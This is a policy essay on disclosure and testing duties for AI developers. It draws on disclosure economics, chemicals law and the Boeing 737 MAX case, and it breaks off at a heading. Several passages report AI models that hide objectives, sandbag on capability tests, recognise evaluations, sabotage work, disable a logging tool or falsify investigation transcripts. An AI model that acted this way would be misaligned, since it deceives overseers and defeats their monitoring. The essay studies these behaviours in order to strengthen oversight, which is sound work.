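A company that has never looked for a hazard has nothing to disclose. In the invented case, the developer learned about the logging fault only because its safety team chose to test an early checkpoint. If the law required the company to report what such tests found, a cautious manager might tell the team to test only the final model. Kolt and colleagues raised this worry when they proposed reporting duties for AI developers.

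Since the early 1980s, economists have studied whether a duty to disclose discourages testing, mostly with models of companies that sell ordinary products. In these models, the answer depends largely on how buyers interpret a company's silence and whether the company can profit from finding a fault.

### How silence can reveal bad news

Early theory suggested that disclosure duties might be unnecessary. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered sellers who all know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Suppose ten sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3 and so on to 10. If they all keep quiet, buyers can't tell the goods apart and pay the average, 5.5. Any seller whose goods are worth 6 or more would do better to prove it. Buyers then pay the silent sellers only 3, the average of the remaining goods, so the sellers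 with goods worth 4 and 5 also gain by proving it. This continues until only the worst seller is silent, and buyers can infer that its goods are worth 1. Economists call this *unravelling*. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop early if some company managers have nothing to disclose to investors. The same can happen with products, because buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding something or doesn't know. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, write that companies with bad news can "ride on the coattails" of companies that never investigated.

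A seller may also choose whether to find out the quality of its product. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that, paradoxically, sellers test quality and disclose the results unless the law makes disclosure mandatory.

### A worked example

In an illustrative example, an AI system is worth 100 to buyers if a test shows it is safe and 20 if the test shows it is hazardous. Both results are equally likely, so buyers will pay 60 for a system they believe nobody has tested. Outsiders can't see whether the developer ran a test.

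Under a duty to disclose, a test gives the developer an even chance of 100 or 20. That averages 60, the same as for an untested system, so any test that costs money leaves the developer worse off, and no developer tests.

If disclosure is voluntary and buyers assume that silence means bad news, they pay only 20 for a system without results. Testing raises a developer's average price to 60, so each developer has reason to pay up to 40 for a test. Developers as a group gain nothing from this, because they would all have received 60 if buyers had believed that nobody tested.

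Now suppose that half of developers have test results. Of four typical developers, one can prove that its system is safe, one knows that its system is hazardous, and two know nothing. Only the developer with proof of safety discloses its results. Buyers pay each of the others the average of 20, 60 and 60, which is about 47, so the developer with the hazardous system gains about 27 by not disclosing.

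A duty to disclose discourages testing much less if developers can repair the hazards they find. If a repair costs 30 and makes the system worth 100, a developer that discovers a hazard ends up with 70 instead of 20. Testing then yields 85 on average, and it is worthwhile if it costs up to 25, even though the developer must disclose the result.

| Situation | Value without a test | Average value with a test, before its cost | Most a developer would pay for a test |
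|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose, no repair possible | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Voluntary disclosure, buyers read silence as bad news | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Voluntary disclosure, half of developers hold results | About 47 | About 73 | About 27 |
| Duty to disclose, repair costs 30 | 60 | 85 | 25 |

More testing isn't always better in these models. Without repairs, the tests in the example make no system safer, so a developer who pays 40 for a test wastes that money. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise something's value from information that only provides foreknowledge. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. The example supports this conclusion when repairs are possible. Testing then has an average combined value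 of 25 to everyone, which is what a developer would pay for it under the duty. With voluntary disclosure and suspicious buyers, the developer would pay up to 65.

Polinsky and Shavell are less sure that the duty is better. In their model, buyers use test results to decide whether to buy at all, so good results are useful even if nobody repairs anything. A duty to disclose informs buyers of bad results and spares companies that never tested from unfair suspicion. Voluntary disclosure leads more companies to test, because they can withhold bad results, and some of those companies get good results, which they publish. Either rule can be better, and they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which.

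### Which assumptions fit AI developers?

Outsiders can observe some AI testing. Large developers publish the kinds of risk they test for, so readers will suspect the worst if a report on a new model leaves out a hazard that the developer's last report covered. Unravelling could work fairly well for these standard tests, but it can't work for an unexpected finding about one checkpoint, because outsiders don't know there was anything to find.

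A developer that hasn't tested for something would also struggle to prove that it hasn't. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify a company's ignorance, but that the state has some chance of discovering what a company knows because it can compel testimony under oath. A regulator with similar powers, or an embedded evaluator who could read the test logs, might make a duty to disclose work as the model assumes. If nobody can find out what a developer knows, the developer can ignore the duty, which then neither reveals bad news nor discourages testing.

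Another assumption in the models is that a company can prove good news. AI developers can rarely do this for safety, because a system that passes every test may still fail in circumstances that nobody tried. *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner 2004) describes the same imbalance for chemicals. A study that finds no cancer in rats leaves many other harms and conditions untested, while a study that does find cancer is hard for the manufacturer to overcome, even if nobody knows what it means for humans. If a clean result raises a system's value only to 70 in the example, and a bad one still lowers it to 20, a developer that tests under the duty loses 15 on average, before counting the cost of the test.

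AI developers have reasons to test their models whether or not they must disclose the results. A model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, and engineers have to measure the cheating to fix it. A duty to disclose is unlikely to stop tests that a company needs to build something people will buy. The incentive to test is weaker for faults that customers wouldn't notice or mind, such as an ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

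The example also assumes that the people who might be harmed are the ones paying. Suppose instead that the hazard would hurt only outsiders, so buyers pay 100 for the system whether or not it has the hazard. Under a duty to disclose, a test has an even chance of revealing the hazard, which the regulator would then order the developer to repair at a cost of 30. Testing therefore lowers the developer's average earnings from 100 to 85, even if the test is free. This version probably best fits catastrophic risks, which are the main focus of AI laws.

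Liability could restore some of the incentive to test. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic analysis, the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference under *strict liability*, which makes a company pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't need the information, while the company wants to know what it may have to pay. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and an AI catastrophe could easily cause more harm than that.

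Finally, developers usually suspect a problem before they run a formal test. For example, an engineer may notice odd behaviour during training and have to decide whether to investigate. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* shows that a duty to disclose no longer produces the ideal outcome when sellers already know more than buyers before investigating. A developer that suspects a problem has more to lose from a formal test than the even odds in the example imply, and the public has more to gain.

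### What chemical companies knew and didn't report

American chemicals law has combined a duty to disclose with very weak duties to test, so it offers a rough check on the theory. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical and "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), unless it knows the agency already has the information. According to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*, the provision responded to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to reveal dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

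The duty covers preliminary evidence. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) says that if an animal study shows a significant increase in tumours, the company should consider reporting it at once, without first weighing it against other evidence. EPA had concluded from recent enforcement cases that some companies were wrongly discounting such results. Companies replied that EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which EPA denied. They also complained that its very high penalties discouraged them from reviewing old studies and reporting what they found.

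This is a version of the economists' problem, except that the companies had already paid for the studies and the penalties discouraged them from reading their own files. EPA responded with a one-time offer. A company that signed up by May 1991 and searched its records would pay $15,000 for each late study involving effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to $1 million in total. One with only animal studies to report would reach that cap after about 167 of them and could submit more without further penalty. A company official had to certify that the final report was complete, and EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that stayed out. It later allowed extensions for companies with many records, but EPA (1991) said it would look unfavourably on requests from those that had submitted nothing by late November.

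By most accounts, the programme brought in more than 10,000 late studies and reports. The EPA Alumni Association puts the total of substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000. If that total includes the programme's submissions, companies sent in a large share of it only because they were offered reduced penalties.

The late studies count against the simplest version of the theory, because chemical companies evidently kept testing under a duty to disclose. They often failed to report the results, however, and the duty may have discouraged so little testing because they didn't expect anyone to enforce it. The programme can't show what they would have done if they had believed EPA would catch every omission.

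DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, is a particularly serious case of failing to report. In 2004 EPA accused the company of withholding information it had had for years, including a 1981 finding that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and evidence that the chemical had reached public drinking water near a DuPont plant in West Virginia. The company settled in 2005 for $16.5 million, with $10.25 million as a penalty and $6.25 million for environmental projects. People outside the agency had uncovered the problem first. Wagner and Walker (2020) recount that it took a farmer whose livestock were dying, a persistent lawyer and some luck to trace the deaths to DuPont's waste.

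DuPont broke section 8(e) by withholding a result from tests of its workers' blood. A company that used the same chemical but never ran those tests would have had no such result to disclose, so it could not have committed that violation.

### How many chemicals had nobody tested?

In 1998 the EPA looked at the roughly 3,000 chemicals made in or imported into the United States in volumes above a million pounds a year. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* (Lin 2010) reports that the EPA found no public toxicity information for nearly half of them and a full set of basic information for only 7 percent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, put the share with full screening data at 47 percent. The EPA counted only public information, so its figures combine chemicals that nobody had tested with chemicals whose makers hadn't published the results.

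The rule for new chemicals gives clearer evidence. A company had to notify EPA before making a new chemical and include any health or environmental test data it already held, but it did not have to run any tests. Lin reports that only 15 percent of these notices contained health and safety test data. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reviewed EPA's programme and likewise found that companies generally didn't test new chemicals voluntarily (GAO 2005). EPA had to predict toxicity from the structures of similar chemicals, using models that were not always accurate.

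Wagner gives several reasons besides the duty to disclose for companies to avoid testing. Long-term studies are expensive, customers seldom reward a company for running them, and a bad result can become evidence in lawsuits by people who otherwise couldn't prove what made them ill. Most of these reasons would remain if Congress repealed section 8(e). The chemicals record therefore shows that a duty to disclose doesn't produce testing by itself, but it provides little evidence about how much testing the duty prevents.

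There is also some evidence that disclosure leads companies to reduce hazards, as the repair version of the example predicts. California's Proposition 65 makes companies disclose certain cancer-causing chemicals in their products and pollution. Wagner cites research by David Roe, who argued that Californian companies cut these chemicals significantly compared with companies in the rest of the country. Companies that could substitute another ingredient were presumably like a developer that can repair a fault cheaply.

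### "No data, no market"

It was hard for EPA to make companies test chemicals because it first had to make a formal rule. To do that, it had to establish either that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that production and exposure would be substantial. The first option required EPA to have evidence of danger before it could require the tests that would provide such evidence. Lin reports that a rule could take two to ten years, and that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 chemicals since 1979. Congress changed the law in 2016 so that EPA could order tests without a full rulemaking.

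The European Union instead made companies responsible for supplying safety data. Under the "No data, no market" article of its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company can't make a chemical in the EU or import it in quantities of a tonne or more a year without registering it, subject to some exemptions. The registration must include specified safety data, with more required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. European regulators have since found many registrations incomplete, and companies can fill some gaps with results from similar chemicals instead of new tests. Even so, a lack of safety data is a problem for a company in Europe, while it could be an advantage for one in the United States.

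American law already follows the European approach for pesticides and medicines, whose makers must submit toxicity tests before selling them. Lin writes that these rules ensure at least some testing but do not guarantee that companies discover every serious risk, as lawsuits over the painkiller Vioxx illustrate.

In the version of the worked example where a hazard hurts only outsiders, an untested system brought in 100 and a tested one 85. If the law keeps untested systems off the market, an untested system brings in nothing, so the developer would pay up to 85 for a test, and the duty to disclose no longer discourages testing.

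### Adding a duty to test

Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion in general terms. They argue that if the government could perfectly regulate how companies acquire information, it should also make them disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing well. For example, American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

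An AI law that only listed required tests would have similar gaps. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, but a developer could meet a loosely worded duty with an easy test. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard. For AI, this is a reason to let the overseer set a minimum difficulty and level of effort for each test, including how hard the developer must try to bring out a dangerous ability.

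The law should also cover hazards that aren't on the list. American product liability law offers a usable standard, since it treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. But as Lin explains, nobody can enforce this duty to test until somebody is injured and sues. Lin proposes treating a failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance, so that a court could order testing before anyone had to prove an injury. An AI statute could do this more simply by letting a regulator penalise a developer that ignored a clear warning sign. Such a rule would go further than the duty in business insurance to make a reasonable search, which covers only information that already exists.

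In the invented case, the required tests could include checks at set points during training for interference with monitoring. A manager would then gain nothing by telling the safety team to wait for the final model. If an engineer noticed gaps in the logs between those points, the general duty would require the developer to find out why.

Both duties need proportionate penalties. If testing costs a developer an average of 15 in repairs plus 5 for the test, the expected penalty for skipping the test has to exceed 20. Developers will also run many tests that no law requires, and these may reveal hazards that regulators failed to anticipate. A developer that promptly reports a bad result from an optional test should normally get time to repair the fault before any penalty applies. Otherwise the duty to disclose would still discourage optional tests.

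## What a developer knows about a trained model, and where the legal analogies fail

A developer could run every test the law requires, report every result and still not know that its model has a dangerous tendency. An AI model is a *learned system*, meaning that its behaviour results from training on data rather than from instructions people wrote, so it can have properties nobody has noticed. Untested chemicals raise the same problem, but in most of the disclosure cases somebody knew the fact or had written it down, and the courts had to decide who should have passed it on. VEPCO's engineer had heard about the fault at North Anna, Kircher had notes of the meetings at BarChris, and Maryland's prosecutors had Boblit's confession on file.

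Much of what an overseer wants still fits the older cases. Staff have a test result once they have run the test, and an engineer wrote the rules for scoring a model's attempts in training. Managers know why they approved a release, and an incident usually leaves records once somebody notices it. The two-page note in the invented case also fits, because a safety team ran a test and wrote down what happened.

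The note doesn't record whether the repair removed the model's tendency to evade monitoring or only taught it to leave that one logging tool alone. The engineers may not know either, and if they don't, no disclosure rule can get the answer from them.

### Tendencies that no record mentions

Researchers study this problem with *auditing games*. One team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the known errors of *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

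Four teams investigated. The three that could study the model's weights and search its training data all found the objective. The fourth could only query the model through an interface and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from a single game how much each contributed.

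The people who planted the objective could have described it in a sentence. But when a tendency arises by accident, nobody can do that, so the developer's own staff have to search for it as the teams did. An overseer who receives only documents is in a worse position than the team that failed, because that team could query the model.

Later games suggest the search is hard even with good tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that replayed the same game with tools for chat, data search and interpretability (examining a model's internal workings). It found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42 percent. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop it.

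For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Their investigating agent could make ten guesses about each model. Its guesses included the right behaviour 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools that read the model's internals did worse overall, so access to the weights isn't always what an auditor needs most.

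The agent's success also depended heavily on how the behaviour had entered the model. Across the tools, it succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models trained by the method that was easiest to audit and 22.2 percent on those trained by the hardest. An auditor of a real model doesn't know how a hidden flaw would have arisen, so it can't tell which figure is closer to its own chance of finding one. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely during training.

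### What "we found nothing" means

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do or tends to do. Two testers who differ in effort or skill can honestly report different results for the same model.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors examined five models, two of which concealed their abilities in tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly, having missed one of the concealing models and accused all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example brought out the full abilities of both concealing models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors couldn't always tell which was which. An opposing team had built the models to fool the auditors, and one such game can't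 provide a general success rate. But it does show that a finding about a model's abilities may depend on whether the developer let the auditor train it.

Ordinary settings can matter as much. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. One model can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, it behaved like a version trained only on correct advice until 90 percent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A developer that tested only with reasoning on could truthfully report no change, while a customer who turned it off to save money would get the worse behaviour.

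A negative result may only slightly lower the chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models have one, and that an auditor's search never raises a false alarm but finds a hidden objective only 13 percent of the time, the success rate of a single attempt by Anthropic's agent. The auditor finds 26 objectives and clears 974 models, of which 174 still have one. The chance that a cleared model has a hidden objective is therefore about 18 percent, compared with 20 percent before the search. If the search succeeds 42 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 13 percent.

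A developer or auditor can estimate how often a search finds flaws only by testing it on models with planted flaws. A report on a search that found nothing should therefore include the results of such a test, along with the model version, its settings, the tools the testers used and the time they spent. Without these details, readers can't tell how thorough the search was. By contrast, BarChris's unfilled orders totaled $2.4 million regardless of how thoroughly anyone checked.

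### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an order book opened by an accountant, a model may also change its behaviour when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. It scored them by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored highest in its company's family. The results also depended on how the models were asked, because using the same questions for every model understated the score by up to 0.08.

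Reading a model's reasoning can give the wrong impression of how well it recognizes tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 percent of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without being asked 11 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so only 2.3 percent of the time. An overseer who read only the transcripts would probably have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

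The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled robots in simulated hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent when it didn't. Two other open models showed the same pattern. In one episode, however, a model suspected a test, guessed that the testers wanted it to follow a hazardous instruction, and followed it. Kaplan also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test.

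*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were not reliable.

A developer can reduce the problem by reporting how well the model recognised each test and by giving overseers records from real use. Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activations so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Hua and colleagues did this with a model they had trained to behave differently in tests, but an overseer can't do it through an ordinary interface.

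### Records that agents write

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research reported that agents in the Hugging Face breach had deliberately falsified parts of more than 7 percent of the transcripts in the investigation. The investigators relied on an OpenAI model for much of the analysis.

Courts trust business records partly because employees who falsify them risk dismissal or prosecution, which AI agents don't face. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but that could be true even if an agent had made up a transcript's contents. An attestation about AI records should therefore also state which records come from systems that the agents couldn't alter. An overseer could then compare an agent's account of its actions with, for example, network traffic that a separate system had recorded.

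Using another developer's model for the analysis would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But it would require sending sensitive records to a rival's system, unless the overseer could run an open model on the developer's own machines. People would still need to check a random sample, because any model can misread a transcript.

### Disclosures that expire

BarChris's prospectus went out of date over months, but a developer may change a model several times during an audit. Companies also update released models without changing their names. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Customers can change a model too, and other studies Kaplan cites found that even harmless additional training can weaken safety training.

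A duty to update must specify which changes require a new report. If every checkpoint required one, a developer would send far more reports than anyone could read. The developer could instead run a fixed set of tests after each change to the model's training, default settings or tools, and report any result that shifts by more than an agreed amount.

Small samples make such shifts hard to detect. Kaplan asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4 to 0.9 percent would be a real change. With 1,000 answers from each version, that would be 4 misaligned answers against 9. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. But the data would also be compatible with a rise of 1.2 percentage points, so "no significant change" would be a misleading summary. Kaplan argues that anyone who reports no change should say how large a change the test could have missed.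 The developer should also compare two samples from the same unchanged model, to see how much its answers vary by chance.

Kaplan's method can detect shifts of a few percentage points, which is useful for common faults. It would miss a dangerous action that became ten times more likely but still occurred only once in 10,000 attempts. A fixed set of tests also can't detect changes in anything it doesn't measure, and averaging its results can hide other changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change even though two of them shifted clearly.

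### Which findings matter?

Investors, regulators and insurers know from long experience which facts matter about accounts, reactors or fires. AI evaluators disagree about more basic questions, such as whether a model's remark that it is in a test undermines the result. One evaluator withheld its assessment over such remarks, while Knecht and colleagues found that the remarks made little difference to behaviour. A developer deciding whether to report them could find a competent expert to support either choice.

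*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test inside Anthropic in which a human auditor, helped by an automated one, examined five models. Three had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage. The auditor identified all five models correctly within two hours. But one of the two harmless models had given a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. The auditor found no other clear example of sabotage by the harmless models and gave each less than a 50 percent chance of being a saboteur.

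Under the "total mix" test from *TSC Industries*, the false report was probably material because it made the auditor more suspicious. But if a single strange transcript is material, a developer that runs thousands of tests will have many to report. There is no agreed standard for how many there must be, or how strange they must be, before a developer should mention them.

A law listing what developers must always report could include specified measurements, such as the rate of false reports in a standard monitoring test. Developers would then report these measurements whatever the results, though regulators would have to revise the list often.

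### Does a company know what its agents recorded?

A company knows things through people, so the law treats it as knowing what certain employees know, as the licensing board did with VEPCO. AI agents now write code, run tests and monitor other agents, and they may record a serious problem that no employee reads.

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the program's records don't become the company's knowledge the way an employee's knowledge does. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 likewise counts what certain *individuals* in a business know, mainly its senior managers and those who arrange its insurance. But the reasonable search the Act requires could cover an AI agent's log.

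In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), automated systems had traded one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side knew that the other was making a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program did only what he had written. This approach is much less useful for a learned system, because no programmer wrote its decision rules.

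In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the automated auditor almost always flagged the sabotage by two of the three saboteurs in its notes on individual transcripts, but not in its overall summary. The human auditor found the evidence by opening the transcripts with the most worrying scores. If a manager at a company had read only the summary, nobody there would have known about the sabotage, even though the company's own system had recorded it many times.

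The American nuclear rule that covers only what a licensee has "identified" as significant would leave room for argument about alerts that no one had opened. An AI law could settle this by treating a company as knowing about any alert from its monitoring system after a fixed period, say three days, whether or not anyone had read it. The company would not be presumed to know about logs that no monitor had flagged, though a reasonable search might have to cover them. But a company could reduce its alerts by making its monitor less sensitive, so an overseer would also need to test the monitor.

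Under the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, the law treats some companies that avoid learning a fact much as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong company called Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The US Supreme Court held that a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning it, and that recklessness or negligence isn't enough.

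A developer would resemble Pentalpha if it strongly suspected its agents of falsifying logs and switched off the check that would have confirmed it. A developer that had only collected more logs than its staff could read would not be wilfully blind, because it took no action to avoid the truth. A developer that thought there was a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic fault and didn't investigate would not be wilfully blind either, because 5 percent isn't a high probability in the Court's sense, although it is far too high to ignore. Wilful blindness therefore can't replace a duty to test.

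### When more data can replace access

If the important facts are in the model, an overseer needs some access to it. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much. They varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries or transcripts, and computing capacity. Computing capacity here means the size of the *probe*, the small neural network that carries out the audit, not the computation needed to run the model.

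They trained probes with many combinations of these resources, ran each combination 64 times, and drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good audits. Where a curve joins a combination with little access and much data to one with more access and less data, an auditor can make up for less access with more data, or the reverse.

| Audit task | Models | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
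|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect whether the developer returned the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Adds 0.08 AUROC from the raw score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer and 0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps beyond the smallest probes |
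| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Adds 0.13 AUROC from the first internal layer the probe sees, then 0.01 or less from each further layer | Adds about 0.17 AUROC without internal layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |

For the first task, a basic check for discrimination, data and computing capacity can largely replace access to the model's internals. The gap between groups is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can calculate it from the outputs alone. A developer with trade secrets to protect could reasonably offer the auditor more queries instead of a look inside the model.

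In the second task, an auditor sends one input and a dishonest developer returns the model's answer to a different one. With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. An overseer who tests a model only through the developer's interface therefore has to trust that the answers are genuine. A developer would find it harder to fake the model's internal values as well as its predictions.

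Lie detection falls between the two. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one internal layer, so thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. It scored 0.98 with both 3,000 transcripts and one layer. For Mistral's model, however, more data could make up for the missing layers. A law based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

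These probes had learned from lies that the researchers had told the models to tell. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new ones. When a model lied by choosing a different answer under pressure, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, about the same as guessing. More transcripts often made performance on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probes fit the familiar ones too closely. A larger probe raised the score by only 0.03 on average.

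Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing capacity together for each type of audit. That is sensible, but their numbers are a weak basis for setting those levels. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs. The published curves show the best of the 64 runs, so a typical auditor would do worse, although better methods might do more with the same resources. The researchers had thousands of correctly labelled examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault wouldn't have. They also didn't vary access to training data or internal documents, which were very useful in the game run by Marks and colleagues.

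### What each arrangement has to add

Access on request has to cover the model as well as the paperwork. For serious hazards, an overseer should be able to run the relevant versions, change their settings, read their internal activations and train them further. The developer could keep the weights on its own machines and provide the computing power. It would also need to label each answer with the model version and date, and correct any answer that became untrue before the audit report came out.

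A duty to disclose needs a definition of knowledge that includes unread alerts. It also needs an accompanying duty to test, which the record on chemicals supports. Developers should have to explain how they got each result. Otherwise a company could comply by sending a long list of clean results from tests too weak to find anything. Updates should go to everyone who relied on the earlier disclosure, including auditors who have finished their work.

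Standing access avoids some of these problems, because an embedded evaluator can look at the current version without waiting for an update. But even with full access, the evaluator can't examine logs the company has deleted or rely on logs an agent could rewrite. Evaluators also need permission to run models, which the August investigators lacked for the main model in the breach.

All three arrangements therefore need a duty to preserve records and models. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, so 100 checkpoints take up 200. Storing them at ordinary cloud prices costs a few thousand dollars a month, a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model.

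Security is a better objection, since a thief could steal any checkpoint the company keeps. OpenAI had good reason to encrypt the main model after the breach. A preservation rule could allow encryption as long as an overseer could later have the model run in an isolated system under supervision. It could also limit the number of copies by covering only checkpoints that failed a safety test, were involved in an incident or served as the starting point for a repair.

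In the invented case, such a rule would preserve the checkpoint that switched off the logging tool. An auditor could run both that checkpoint and the final model on the original task, and then on tasks with other monitoring tools that the repair hadn't covered. If the final model left the logging tool on but disabled the others, the auditor would have learned something that no one could have learned from the safety team's note.

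## How missing information is found and penalised

A duty to preserve a failed checkpoint, or to tell an overseer about it, does little if the developer can ignore the duty without anyone noticing. Access on request has a similar weakness, because a developer can answer most of a question and let the overseer believe the answer is complete. Investigators eventually worked out in detail what Boeing had left out about its 737 MAX airliner, but nobody knows how many companies have broken New York City's law on hiring software.

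### What Boeing told one half of the regulator

Before an American airline can fly a new airliner, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether the aircraft is airworthy and how much extra training its pilots need. Separate FAA groups made these decisions for the Boeing 737 MAX. In August 2016 the training group provisionally decided that pilots of the previous 737 could learn the new one in a few hours on a computer. Boeing badly wanted this result, because airlines would otherwise have had to pay for full-flight simulator sessions.

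The decision rested partly on Boeing's description of MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. In 2015 Boeing staff told the training group that MCAS worked only in sharp, high-speed turns that passenger flights don't normally make. Boeing later extended it to nearly the whole speed range, including take-off and landing speeds. It told the airworthiness group about the change but not the training group.

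In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told either of them. Until then, this was an internal failure of the kind regulators had blamed VEPCO for at North Anna. Boeing admitted that the two men then concealed the change on purpose. When an FAA employee asked the chief pilot about the simulator session, he didn't mention the change. He also asked the training group to leave MCAS out of its report, saying that it operated outside normal flight. The group agreed, so pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS.

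The training group learned about the change only after a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. A second crash, in Ethiopia, killed 157 the following March. This account comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), in which Boeing accepted the facts. The company never went to trial over them, and a jury acquitted the chief pilot, Mark Forkner, of fraud in 2022.

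The case suggests that neither requests nor disclosure is enough alone. An FAA employee asked, though perhaps not precisely enough. Boeing could also claim to have told "the FAA", since one FAA office knew. That office's files contained the information the training group was missing, so the FAA could have found the omission by comparing what Boeing had given each of them. AI developers now report to several bodies in Europe and America, which could make similar comparisons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors systematically compare a company's public documents with its private ones.

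### Boeing's settlement and the 2020 Act

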